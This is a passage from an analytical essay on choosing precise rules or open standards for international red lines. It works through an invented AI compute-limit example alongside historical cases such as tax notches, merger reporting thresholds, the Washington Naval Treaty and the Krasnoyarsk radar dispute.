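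Caution also has a downside, because a vague limit discourages some harmless conduct. In the invented AI case, stopping a dangerous project saves 20 units and stopping a harmless one loses 1. Suppose a ban on "seriously dangerous" projects is vague enough to make the two states cancel 30 harmless projects and three additional dangerous ones. The vagueness saves 60 units and loses 30. But if the dangerous projects are also the most valuable to the states running them, the states may cancel the harmless ones first. Cancelling 30 harmless projects and only one additional dangerous one would be a net loss of 10.

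These conditions are easier to meet when one state is warning another than when both must hold back. A state that makes a deterrent threat may be happy for its rival to stay well short of the line. Under a mutual limit, each side must be able to see that the other is complying, which requires knowing what counts as compliance.

The other common reason for vagueness is that it makes agreement easier. International agreements usually need everyone's consent, and Bodansky points out that a vague term lets each government keep its own position. In the 1992 climate convention, governments accepted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" because they did not have to agree on what it meant. They could not have agreed on a precise rule such as equal emissions per person. Papić (2021), in *In Defense of Uncertainty*, argues that unclear rules in international law are usually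 deliberate rather than badly drafted, and that they provide at least some regulation where states disagree too much for anything clearer. One of her examples is the duty in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The International Court of Justice read it as a duty to reach a result, not merely to try, but it remains unclear what a particular government has to do.

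Papić does not recommend vagueness when a clear rule is possible. She also reports the opposing view of the international lawyer Thomas Franck, who thought that vague rules make it harder to know what to do and easier to excuse not doing it. Franck pointed to the high level of compliance with clear rules, such as those protecting embassies. Papić doubts that clarity fully explains this compliance, since states may have other reasons to comply. She seems right, because every government with an embassy abroad wants other governments to leave that embassy alone.

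A vague term is hardest to justify in a red line. It is more defensible where the parties can tolerate disagreement over its meaning for a long time, as they have with the disarmament duty.

Governments that cannot agree on a strict rule can sometimes agree on a lax one. Bodansky mentions a European treaty on sulphur pollution that required a 30% cut in emissions, a precise target weak enough for most states to accept. He thinks a weak rule is usually harder to agree on than a standard, because it makes plain which side got its way. But a weak rule may be worth the embarrassment. In the builder example, a known limit of 110 is looser than the 100 both sides had in mind. Compared with a limit that might be anywhere from 50 to 150, it raises the builder's expected gain from 95 to 110, and the rival faces 15 fewer weapons and never has to impose the penalty.

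## Place a numerical line and count its errors

Two governments that agree to use a number still have to choose one, and any number will give the wrong answer in some cases. Lawmakers can rarely write a rule about the harm itself, because the harm shows only later, so they use a proxy, something an official can observe beforehand that usually goes with the harm. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses the minimum driving age as an example. Lawmakers want only responsible people to drive, but responsibility is hard to check, so the law goes by age. An age limit of sixteen keeps a careful fifteen-year-old off the road (over-inclusion) and lets a reckless twenty-year-old drive (under-inclusion). Raising the limit to eighteen would stop more reckless drivers, but also more careful ones.

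Critics of rules often object to this crudeness. *Problems with Rules* (Sunstein, 1995) describes their complaint that human affairs are too varied for rules to cover well, and one of its remedies is to let officials and citizens soften a rule's hard edges. Schauer explains that this can only go so far, because a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even where it gives the wrong answer. If the driving age is sixteen and a police officer lets every fifteen-year-old who seems careful drive on, she is treating sixteen as a rule of thumb, and the law she actually enforces is that responsible people may drive. An official could take a middle course by judging each case but counting the value of having a rule among the reasons for sticking to it. Rival governments would struggle to keep this up, since each would find good reasons for its own exceptions.

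Extending a rule beyond its wording also tends to be more contentious than making exceptions to it. Schauer observes that an official who lets a well-behaved guide dog into a restaurant despite a "No dogs allowed" rule seems to claim less authority than one who uses the rule to keep out bears and pigs, although he warns that this impression depends on which official mistakes one thinks are worse. Similarly, a government that overlooks a harmless crossing of a red line only gives up a chance to respond. If it punishes conduct short of the line for being just as harmful as a crossing, its rival will say that it moved the line afterwards.

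### Three places for the line

Some errors hardly matter. Korobkin mentions a ban on leaving any garbage in a park. The ban is over-inclusive because some garbage would rot harmlessly, but picnickers can easily take it home. A rule that makes every manufacturer install a particular safety device may waste much more, because the design of some products already makes the device redundant. A drafter therefore has to consider how serious each kind of error is as well as how often it happens.

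The invented AI example uses training compute as the proxy. Missing a dangerous project causes a loss of 20 units, and stopping a harmless one causes a loss of 1. In this example, dangerous projects tend to use more compute than harmless ones, but a few dangerous projects are small and some harmless ones are large. The drafters are considering three lines.

| Line | Dangerous projects stopped (of 10) | Harmless projects stopped (of 90) | Yearly cost if a miss costs 20 | Yearly cost if a miss costs 100 |
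|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 1 | 6 × 20 + 1 = 121 | 6 × 100 + 1 = 601 |
| Middle | 8 | 12 | 2 × 20 + 12 = 52 | 2 × 100 + 12 = 212 |
| Low | 10 | 60 | 0 + 60 = 60 | 0 + 60 = 60 |

If a miss counts as 20 units of loss, the middle line gives the lowest total loss. The high line almost never stops a harmless project, but its total loss is greater than the 90 units that would result from banning all 100 projects. If a miss counts as 100 units, the low line gives by far the lowest total loss, even though six out of seven projects it stops are harmless.

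Moving from the high line to the middle one stops four more dangerous projects and 11 more harmless ones, or 2.75 harmless projects for each dangerous one. Moving from the middle line to the low one stops two more dangerous projects and 48 more harmless ones, or 24 for each. A lower line is worth having when:

cost of a miss ÷ cost of stopping a harmless project > extra harmless projects stopped ÷ extra dangerous projects stopped

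If a miss is weighted at 20 and stopping a harmless project at 1, the ratio is 20 and the middle line is the best choice. The low line becomes the best choice once the ratio passes 24. Only the ratio matters, so the middle line would still be best with weights of 200 and 10.

The middle line is the best of the three for any ratio between 2.75 and 24, so the drafters need only a rough estimate of the ratio. But a ratio of 20 is near the top of that range, and a small error in the forecast could make the low line the best choice. If the low line stopped 50 harmless projects instead of 60, its errors would total 50 units, less than the middle line's total. The drafters can safely reject the high line, but they should be less sure of their choice between the other two.

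The two states may want different lines even if they agree on every number. Suppose one state runs three quarters of both the harmless and the dangerous projects. Suppose also that each state loses the value of its own cancelled projects but suffers the danger from its rival's. If the line drops from middle to low, the larger state loses 36 units in harmless projects and avoids 10 units of danger, while the smaller state loses 12 and avoids 30. The smaller state will therefore push for the low line, though the two together would be 8 units worse off than under the middle line.

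The two states could settle this by bargaining. The larger state is 26 units better off under the middle line and the smaller one is 18 worse off, so if the larger state made a concession worth between 18 and 26 units, perhaps on tariffs, both would be better off than under the low line. Korobkin thinks that clear rules make such deals easier. Someone who wants to play music above a fixed noise limit knows that he needs his neighbours' permission, but under a ban on "unreasonable" noise he may not know whether he has to ask. Such deals could also correct individual errors, with one state offering a concession in return for its rival's consent to a harmless project above the line. Clear rules lose this advantage when bargaining is very difficult, as it often is between rivals.

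### A neutral panel instead of a line

Suppose instead that the two states adopt a standard forbidding seriously dangerous projects, and a neutral panel applies it. The panel judges 90% of the dangerous projects and 90% of the harmless ones correctly. Each year it misses one dangerous project, a loss of 20 units, and stops nine harmless ones, a loss of 9. The total loss is 29, compared with 52 for the best line.

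The panel does better than the high line even though it isn't right more often. The high line is right about 93 projects out of 100, stopping four dangerous ones and allowing 89 harmless ones, but it leads to four times the total loss. Having no limit would be "right" about 90 projects. When dangerous projects are rare, a limit can score well overall while missing most of them, so a drafter should check its accuracy on the dangerous projects alone.

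The panel can be somewhat less accurate than this and still beat the middle line. If it is equally accurate on both kinds of project, it has to be right more than about 82% of the time. It may not manage even that. A panel judging 100 projects a year would have to decide about two a week, and Kaplow doubts that adjudicators short of time will weigh every relevant fact.

The figure of 29 also assumes that the panel hears honest facts. A state with a dangerous project has more reason to lie about it than a state with a harmless one, so dishonesty would mostly add misses, the error that counts for more. If the panel caught only seven of the ten dangerous projects, its figure would rise to 69 units, higher than that of either the middle or the low line. A fixed line also needs honest facts, but only one per project, the amount of training compute.

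Another assumption is that the panel is neutral, which rival governments may be unable to arrange. A biased adjudicator can also misapply a rule, but Korobkin notes that such mistakes are easier to spot and to correct on appeal.

The comparison also assumes that the two states run the same 100 projects under any limit. A fixed line gives them a reason to redesign projects to fall just under it, which would make the lines in the table look better than they are. A panel applying an open test would discourage some harmless projects. If the governments dropped 24 harmless projects that the panel would have allowed, the panel's total would rise to 53 units and it would lose its advantage over the middle line.

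### When mistakes are expensive

Some lawyers argue that standards are especially attractive when the stakes are high, because a rule's errors then do more damage. Bodansky, who draws on Sunstein for this point, gives the example of a rule against bombing chemical factories. The rule would often give the right answer, because the pollution would usually outweigh the military benefit and the attack would already be unlawful under the principle of proportionality. But it would also forbid attacking a factory that was vital to the enemy's war effort, or one where the expected pollution was slight. Military officials therefore prefer the general principles of necessity and proportionality, which let a commander weigh all the facts. They add that legal errors in wartime are too harmful to justify accepting a rule known to cause them.

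This argument works only if commanders would make fewer or less serious mistakes than the ban would cause. A commander who wants to destroy a factory may overrate its military importance, and that mistake could poison a town. High stakes make both the commander's errors and the rule's more harmful.

The same holds for the invented numbers, where higher stakes widen the lead of whichever form loses less through its errors. If every error causes ten times the loss, the panel loses 290 units and the middle line 520, so the panel's lead grows from 23 units to 230. But a panel that is right only 80% of the time loses 58 units at the original stakes, slightly more than the middle line's 52, and raising the stakes tenfold would increase the line's lead from 6 units to 60.

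A strict rule can also be the better choice when only one kind of error becomes more harmful. If a miss does 100 units of harm and stopping a harmless project still does 1, the panel that is right 90% of the time causes 109 units of harm, while the low line causes 60. The panel could do better than the low line again by stopping every project it had doubts about, if it caught all ten dangerous projects and stopped fewer than 60 harmless ones. But that would be a much stricter test than "seriously dangerous", and both governments would have to accept it. In the chemical-factory case, by contrast, wrongly forbidding an attack and wrongly allowing one can both be disastrous, so a strict ban is harder to justify.

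High stakes strengthen the case for a standard in one respect, because they make careful judging worth paying for. Two governments might well commission expert studies of a project whose danger they put at 100 units.

International lawyers have a similar disagreement about the law on the use of force. Waxman (2013), in *Regulating Resort to Force*, traces the preference for flexible standards or fixed rules partly to different views of the threats states face and the usefulness of force. He also traces it to different beliefs about how international law works, including how a rule's form affects outside enforcement and a state's own willingness to comply. Corten (2013) replied that this division between supporters of standards and rules is too neat, because even the lawyers Waxman calls "Bright-Liners" accept that grey zones exist and some balancing is necessary. In his view, most of them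 differ from their opponents in reading the existing prohibition more restrictively.

The main argument against using standards when stakes are high is that disputes also become expensive, and standards produce more of them. Korobkin explains part of the reason with a model of lawsuits. Two sides go to court only if the plaintiff expects to win more than the defendant expects to lose. If their mistakes were random, then in about half of their disagreements each side would be more pessimistic about its own case than its opponent was, and they would settle. But people tend to read open terms in their own favour. In a custody case decided by "the best interests of the child", both parents will usually expect to win, so most of their disagreements can end in court. Two governments arguing over whether a project is "seriously dangerous" are in much the same position, and they may have no court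 to decide the matter.

At the earlier figure of 200 units per serious dispute, the panel loses its lead of 23 units a year over the middle line if it causes more than about one extra dispute every nine years. In that time it would judge about 870 projects and, at 90% accuracy, get 87 of them wrong. Each error would give one government a real grievance, because the panel either stopped its harmless project or allowed a rival's dangerous one. The panel would keep its lead only if the governments let nearly all of these errors pass without a serious dispute. The middle line makes more errors, 14 a year against the panel's ten, but both governments accepted them when they agreed to the number.

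If the harm from a dispute rises in proportion to all the other harms, the panel can still accept one dispute every nine years. If a dispute becomes ten times as harmful while the other harms stay the same, the panel can accept only one every 87 years. This may be why an open test such as proportionality is more acceptable in the law of war than in a red line. Governments that argue over a bombed factory are already at war, but an argument over a red line could start one.

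## Look for ways to stay just below the line

In the hypothetical AI case, a state whose project is slightly over the limit can often shrink it a little instead of cancelling it, and still get most of what it wanted.

Tax economists use the word "notch" for a threshold where a small change in behaviour causes a jump in the tax somebody owes (Slemrod 2013, *Buenas notches*), which rewards people for staying just below it. Pakistan's income tax had thirteen notches for self-employed people between 2006 and 2009. Each bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, not only the part above the threshold, so earning one rupee more than 500,000 added 12,500 rupees to the bill. If the rate rises from 10% to 12.5% at that point, somebody who earns 500,000 rupees keeps 450,000, while somebody who earns 510,000 keeps only 446,250. Nobody takes home more by earning between 500,000 and about 514,000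 than by earning exactly 500,000, and some people who earn more than 514,000 would still rather earn or report 500,000 and pay the lower rate.

Most income taxes give people little reason to stay just below a threshold, because the higher rate applies only to the income above it. A ban on projects above a fixed size creates a much stronger incentive to stay below the line, because a project slightly over it loses its whole value.

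### Measuring the crowd below a threshold

If enough people respond to a notch, an unusual number of cases will fall just on the permitted side, which is called bunching. To measure it, researchers have to estimate how many cases would have been there without the threshold. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, developed a way to do this and applied it to Pakistani tax records. The version in *Essays on Taxation in Limited Tax Capacity Environment* (Waseem, 2013) describes the data as about four million returns, covering everyone who filed from 2006 to 2009.

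Kleven and Waseem counted the taxpayers in each 500-rupee band of income. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands around a threshold, and used the curve to predict how many taxpayers those bands would have held without the threshold. The excess just below the threshold is the bunching. Those extra taxpayers came from above the threshold, so the shortfall there should equal the excess, and Kleven and Waseem widened the range of omitted bands until it did.

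Many self-employed people in Pakistan reported their incomes in exact thousands regardless of the thresholds, which complicates the count because the thresholds were also at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem therefore looked separately at the roughly 40% who did not report exact thousands. Among this group, the excess at the four higher thresholds they studied was between 1.7 and 5.5 times the number of people the curve predicted for a single band. For the full sample, they used similar round numbers without a threshold as a comparison and usually found a somewhat larger response.

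An earlier draft, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), adds strong evidence that the thresholds caused the bunching. A 2008 reform in effect replaced the notches for wage earners with more gradual tax increases. The bunching at the old thresholds disappeared, and the gradual increases produced little or none. This supports the earlier suggestion that a penalty should grow with the size of a violation. A state that expects a small penalty for a small excess has much less reason to stay just below the line, although it may also be more willing to go slightly over.

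Many taxpayers stayed just above a threshold even when earning less would have left them with more money. Of the people who would have been in these income ranges without the threshold, between 51% and 86% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners stayed there. Some had misunderstood the tax, and others may have found it hard to adjust their incomes. Few people stayed in these ranges for more than three years, and the share of taxpayers just below the thresholds grew over time.

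A government planning a large AI project or a new warship is unlikely to overlook the limit for long. Kleven and Waseem estimate that without these obstacles, bunching among the self-employed would be two to seven times as large as they observed, and a government's response should be closer to that estimate. Good results in a limit's first year or two may also mislead drafters, because people have not yet learned how to get around it.

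Bunching does not show how people got below the line. The 2012 draft compared the wages employees declared with the wages their employers reported, and attributed about two-thirds of the wage earners' response to real changes in earnings. Other taxpayers changed tax category. Pakistan taxed people more heavily if at least half their income came from self-employment, and Kleven and Waseem found an excess of people whose share was just under half. Similarly, a state facing a limit on military AI projects could shrink a project, understate its size or call it civilian.

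### Small mergers that nobody reported

A threshold can also determine whether anyone looks at a case. American law forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, a standard that applies to mergers of every size. But the authorities have to find a harmful merger before they can stop it, preferably before the firms have combined. *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (Stapp, 2019) gives the example of El Paso Natural Gas, which bought its only potential rival. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times.

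The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required firms to notify the antitrust agencies before a merger above a certain size. In 2001, an amendment raised the threshold from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million. The amendment changed only which mergers firms had to report, not which mergers were legal.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used the change to test whether firms behave differently when they do not have to report mergers. He compared the newly exempt mergers with those above $50 million, which firms had to report throughout. This helps separate the effect of the new threshold from changes in the economy. He also compared mergers between competitors with other mergers. The exemption saved firms paperwork on both kinds, but an investigation was a greater threat to mergers between competitors, so those should have increased more if firms were responding to the lack of scrutiny.

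Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors rose sharply. The *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) puts the increase at 324 mergers a year. Over ten years, these mergers involved firms with more than $50 billion of output in total. Wollmann attributes nearly all of the increase to the loss of deterrence. The standard still covered these mergers, but it had little effect once firms stopped reporting them to the agencies.

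Wollmann did not measure bunching, partly because merger prices cluster at round numbers. His data include 293 mergers at exactly $50 million and no more than ten in any of the neighbouring $100,000 bands, but also 200 at $45 million and 142 at $55 million. He also noted that the act forbids firms to adjust a price to avoid reporting, though some seem to do so anyway. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below the threshold.

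Firms also became more secretive. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found that mergers with undisclosed prices grew by nearly 50% relative to the rest after the threshold rose. Listed companies must report their total spending on acquisitions each year, so he could sometimes work out a missing price, such as when a company made only one acquisition that year. Most of the prices he recovered were between $10 million and $100 million, and most of these mergers would have had to be reported under the old threshold.

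Stapp accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers, but notes that Wollmann did not show that those mergers did any harm. Wollmann counted two firms as competitors if they had the same industry code, and one code can cover a hundred separate markets. Some firms may have been avoiding a mistaken investigation, or just the expense of reporting. The agencies blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and nine after, too few to tell whether the change affected the number blocked.

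The evidence of harm is better for mergers of kidney dialysis clinics. According to *How to Get Away with Merger*, published by Microeconomic Insights, dialysis mergers exempt from reporting almost entirely escaped enforcement and made care worse, while the agencies policed the reported ones effectively. Requiring firms to report every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have brought about $2 billion in benefits at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis may be an unusually bad case, since patients need treatment close to home and a small merger can leave them with little choice. But it shows that a threshold based on size can miss a lot of harm when the danger depends on something else.

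Two governments could make the same mistake if they required each other to report only projects that use more compute than the ban allows. A lower reporting threshold would let them see projects just below the line.

### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Its preamble lists reducing "the burdens of competition in armament" among its aims (San Diego State University, *Treaty Between the United States of America, the British Empire, France, Italy*, 1922). The treaty capped each power's total tonnage of battleships and other capital ships, so it had to separate these from smaller warships. Any new warship over 10,000 tons, or with guns larger than 8 inches, counted as a capital ship, except aircraft carriers, which had their own limits. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers below that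 line.

All five powers soon built cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, such as Britain's County class and the American Pensacola class. A smaller cruiser would have been at a disadvantage against them, so the normal size came close to the maximum. *Warships After Washington* describes ingenious attempts to fit as much power as possible within the limits. Some states also cheated. Japan's Myōkō class was officially 10,000 tons but exceeded the limit, and the treaty had no inspectors to weigh the ships.

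The line suited Britain badly because the country wanted about seventy cruisers to police its empire, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, and could not afford that many at the new size. Britain tried to lower the limits at conferences in 1927 and 1930. At the second, in London, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers and put those with guns above 6.1 inches in a separate class. Japan then built the Mogami class, each with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and later replaced those guns with 8-inch ones.

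Even so, the 1922 treaty achieved a great deal. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* reports that the United States scrapped thirteen capital ships under construction and two battleships already launched, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Pen and Sword Books, the treaty effectively stopped the building of new battleships for a decade. The powers put some of their effort into cruisers and aircraft carriers instead. The treaty encouraged them to convert unfinished capital ships into carriers rather than scrap them, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty.

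The treaty's 10,000-ton limit on cruisers helped its battleship limit to work, because without it a state could have built a 20,000-ton ship and called it a cruiser. The treaty allowed battleships of up to 35,000 tons, so a state that stayed below 10,000 tons gave up most of what made a battleship dangerous. A 30,000-ton line would have been much easier to get around, because a 29,000-ton ship would have been nearly as useful as the ships the treaty restricted. A drafter can therefore judge a proposed line by imagining the most dangerous thing a rival could build just below it.

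### Grey areas in red lines

A government can also take advantage of a red line that it never agreed to. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, studies how governments do this with a fait accompli, in which a state takes something it wants without asking and its rival must either accept the loss or start a fight to reverse it. Altman sees crises more as a search for ways to gain ground without crossing the rival's red line or firing on its forces than as attempts by each side to convince the other that it is willing to fight, which is the usual account. He argues that a state is most likely to try a fait accompli where a red line has a grey area.

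He tests this on the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, using declassified documents. Berlin was then inside the Soviet zone of occupied Germany. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the Western half of the city but did not attack the Western troops there. The Western powers had a written agreement with the Soviet Union on air corridors to Berlin but no comparable guarantee for land routes. They supplied the city by air, and the Soviet Union would have had to shoot down planes to stop them. Each side acted without firing and left the other to decide whether to start a war.

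In the Cuban case, US President Kennedy had warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive weapons on the island. The Soviet government insisted that its weapons there were defensive while secretly shipping nuclear missiles. Kennedy responded by stopping further shipments at sea rather than bombing the missiles, which again left the Soviets to decide whether to fire.

Altman also collected data on every land grab by fait accompli since 1918. States gained territory this way far more often than by threatening a rival until it gave the territory up. Two-thirds of the land grabs were in grey areas, either islands awkwardly placed between two countries or stretches of unclear border. Altman finds that such areas made it easier to take land without provoking a war.

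The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret on its own. Governments rarely dispute land that clearly belongs to one of them, so grey areas might account for a large share of land grabs even if they offered no tactical advantage. A third of the land grabs took place outside grey areas, which suggests that a clear line helps but is not always enough.

Rules and standards tend to have different grey areas. Because a rule is exact, an adversary can see what it leaves out. The written agreement on Berlin covered planes but not trains, so the Soviet Union could close the railways without breaking it. After Netanyahu drew his red line on enrichment in 2012, Iran kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium below his limit, partly by converting some of it into another chemical form. It also went on installing centrifuges. A list of banned chemicals has the same weakness if chemists can invent one that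 isn't on it, as Soviet chemists did with the novichok nerve agents.

A numerical rule is also open to small violations. If the limit is 100 missiles, a government that builds 101 has clearly crossed it, but its rival will look unreasonable if it goes to war over one missile. A complete ban, like the one on poison gas, is less vulnerable to this.

A standard leaves fewer gaps, but governments can dispute what it means. The Soviet Union could claim that its missiles in Cuba were defensive because whether a weapon is "offensive" depends partly on what its owner intends to do with it. Missiles may become ready to fire while two governments argue over such a word. Kennedy had also specifically named ground-to-ground missiles, which made the Soviet position harder to defend once American planes had photographed them.

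Secrecy weakens both rules and standards, but it usually weakens standards more because the rival has more facts to discover. For example, a photograph can show how many missiles are on an island but not what they are for. An unclear border has the drawbacks of both, because it looks like a rule but each government can read the map in its own favour.

Clearer wording can remove some of these grey areas, but the rival still has to believe that crossing the line will bring a response. In slides published by the research firm NSI (2018), Altman calls a clear public policy "no panacea" and suggests that tripwires are often better. A tripwire is a small force placed where a rival cannot advance without attacking it, like the Western troops in Berlin. Stationing such a force may provoke the rival, and it is easier on an island than around a research project.

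Altman and Miller apply similar reasoning to nuclear programmes and ask how a government could exploit each possible red line to make progress while limiting the punishment. Drafters can test their own limit in the same way by asking a few engineers to plan the most useful project that would still be legal.

### What evasion does to the middle line

In the invented example, the middle line stopped eight of the ten dangerous AI projects and 12 harmless ones, at a cost of 52 units a year. Suppose the two states redesign four of those eight projects to use slightly less compute, so that they fall below the line but are just as dangerous. The line now misses six dangerous projects instead of two, and its cost rises to 6 × 20 + 12 = 132 units. That is more than the cost of banning all 100 projects (90 units) but less than the cost of having no limit (200 units).

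The cost depends on how much danger is left after the redesign.

| Loss caused by each redesigned project | Yearly cost of the middle line |
|---|---|
| 20 (as dangerous as before) | 132 |
| 10 | 92 |
| 2 | 60 |
| 0 | 52 |

If states have to remove half of the danger from their projects to get below the middle line, the loss is 92 units, about the same as banning everything. The redesign has to remove nine-tenths of the danger before the middle line matches the low line's 60 units. The middle line was the best of the three when nobody tried to evade it, but fairly modest evasion changes that.

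Projects can evade the low line too. Each dangerous project that slips below it adds 20 units, bringing the total to 120 with three and 140 with four. If four slip below the middle line unchanged, the low line is still better as long as no more than three slip below the low one. This seems plausible, since a project has to shrink further to get below the low line and is more likely to lose what made it dangerous. However, the low line would stop 60 harmless projects, and both governments would be under pressure to raise it.

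Some redesigning would be welcome. If six of the 12 harmless projects could also shrink below the middle line without giving up anything of value, the loss would fall by 6 units. But one dangerous project that gets through cancels the benefit of 20 harmless ones, so the governments cannot assume that projects clustered just below the line are harmless.

They would also have trouble measuring it. Kleven and Waseem had millions of tax returns, while the two states have 100 projects a year. Suppose about two projects a year would normally fall just below the middle line, and after the limit takes effect there are six. Random variation around two would produce six or more in only about one year in 60, so the governments would have good reason to suspect evasion. But to know that two was normal, they would need to collect the figures before they announce the line. They would still have to work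 out which of the six projects were dangerous, and a rule based only on compute would give them no grounds to stop those projects unless it included a backstop clause.

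## Choose who decides whether the limit was crossed

An open-ended standard could catch AI projects that stay just below a compute threshold, but only if whoever applies it is honest. The standard gives some of the lawmaker's power to the adjudicator, who may use it in ways the lawmaker dislikes.

Bodansky therefore expects lawmakers to write standards when they trust the people who will apply the law, and rules when they don't. In the United States, conservatives who want judges to leave policy to elected legislatures usually prefer rules for this reason. Some political theorists prefer standards, because a judge applying a standard has to take responsibility for the result and give reasons for it, whereas a judge applying a rule can say that her hands are tied. That is an advantage in a court whose judgments other people read and can appeal, but it matters much less if the adjudicator answers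 to nobody.

Governments show the same distrust when they negotiate. After the Kyoto Protocol, the Clinton administration wanted outside adjudicators to police compliance, but it proposed automatic penalties that would have left them no discretion. In 1998, at the conference that founded the International Criminal Court, the United States asked for "clear, precise, and specific definitions of each offense". *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) interprets this request as an attempt to avoid giving the court broad authority.

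They also compare international agreements by how precise the terms are and how much power the states give to an outside body. The two can vary separately:

| | An outside body interprets the terms | The states mostly interpret the terms themselves |
|---|---|---|
| **Precise terms** | The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property | US–Soviet arms control treaties; the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer |
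| **Open terms** | Early European competition law | The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |

European competition law began with quite vague prohibitions, which European courts and officials gradually turned into a detailed body of law. The Vienna Convention had no such court, and governments set precise duties only by writing another treaty two years later. Abbott and colleagues observe that in most areas of international relations, the states that an open-ended term is meant to govern also interpret it, and no legislature can overturn a self-serving interpretation.

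On this account, a wary government should insist on rules when an independent tribunal will apply them. Human rights and trade law fit less neatly, because both use many standards that independent tribunals often apply. Bodansky suggests, as a very partial explanation, that the members of these regimes are more alike and trust the tribunals more. Rivals negotiating a red line lack that similarity and trust.

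### The same states write, obey and judge

States that write a treaty are restricting themselves, whereas a city council that sets a speed limit is mostly restricting other people. States also usually decide for themselves whether they have kept to the treaty. Each would like a rule for its rival and a standard for itself, but the same text has to apply to both. Bodansky thinks the outcome depends on whether a government is thinking mainly about restricting others or about being restricted itself. A government worried about its own freedom will want standards, and he takes the large number of standards in international law as evidence that many governments have this worry.

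A rule constrains a state even when the state judges its own compliance. If a government has promised to keep no more than 100 missiles and has 110, it must hide ten or lie about the number to claim that it kept the promise. If it promised to keep a "reasonable" number, it only has to argue that 110 is reasonable, and it may well believe this.

A standard can sometimes restrain people more than a bright-line rule. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 changes nothing for them, but a sign telling them to drive slowly might bring them down to 40. This depends on the drivers reading the sign in good faith. Abbott and colleagues expect that people will tend to read open-ended terms in their own favor if no outside body has the job of interpreting them.

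The law of self-defence has used both rules and standards. In December 1837, British forces crossed from Canada into New York, then seized and burned the steamer *Caroline*, which had been supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, as US Secretary of State, later insisted that Britain show an immediate and overwhelming need for self-defence. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted this test and replied that the raid had met it. The two governments never agreed on whether it had, but they let the matter drop after Webster accepted Ashburton's expression of regret.

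Bodansky expects governments to agree more readily on whether an armed attack, the UN Charter's test, has occurred. They can still disagree, as they did in the 1980s, when the United States justified its support for rebels in Nicaragua partly as a defence of El Salvador, because Nicaragua had been sending weapons to rebels there. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that supplying weapons to rebels is not an armed attack. The United States had already walked out of the case and did not accept the judgment. But the Charter did narrow the argument, because under Webster's test the two sides would also have disagreed about how urgent the danger was and whether El Salvador had any other choice.

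### A treaty with both forms

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 contained both rules and standards. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared having to build many more nuclear missiles if the other could shoot them down, so both gave up nationwide missile defences. The treaty's rules allowed each country two defended sites, reduced to one in 1974, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each. They also required any new radar that gave early warning of a missile attack to stand on the edge of the country and face outward.

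The treaty did not limit defences against aircraft or short-range missiles. To stop either side from turning these into a disguised missile defence, it forbade giving them the ability to counter "strategic" missiles or testing them "in an ABM mode". The treaty defined neither term.

It also set up a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from the two governments met in private at least twice a year. Either side could raise a complaint or an ambiguity, but the commission had no neutral member and could not find either side in violation. It could settle a question only if both governments agreed on the answer.

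### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983, American intelligence discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border and facing northeast across Soviet territory. If this was an early-warning radar, it plainly broke the treaty. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, and the treaty allowed space-tracking radars anywhere.

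The rule about location was exact, but it applied only to one kind of radar, and a government could dispute which kind it had built. American negotiators complained in 1988, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, that the Soviets had their cover story because the two sides had failed to work out criteria in 1972.

The story was not very convincing, because the radar closely resembled other Soviet early-warning radars and filled a large gap in their coverage. In an internal note of December 1986, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev acknowledged that the radar contradicted the treaty, while his government was still telling the Americans otherwise. In 1988, a five-yearly review of the treaty broke up over the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States was considering calling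 the radar a "material breach", which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty.

In October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "constituted an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviet Union had agreed a month earlier to dismantle it. The article also quoted him saying that the admission gave the Soviet Union the right to demand an answer about American radars in Greenland and England, which he also considered illegal.

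It is unclear how much the rule contributed to this outcome. It did not prevent the breach, and the Soviet Union took six years to admit it, by which time Mikhail Gorbachev was in power and relations had greatly improved. But a standard would probably have done worse. If the treaty had forbidden only radars that contributed significantly to a nationwide defence, the Soviet Union could have argued that the Krasnoyarsk radar was allowed without misdescribing it. The Soviet Union never finished the radar. Its designers had reportedly chosen a frequency poorly suited to guiding interceptors, and its builders had not protected it against nuclear blasts. The CIA reportedly concluded that it was not well designed for missile defence. The inland site seems to have been chosen to save money, since covering the same gap from the edge of the country might have taken two radars in remote northeastern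 Siberia.

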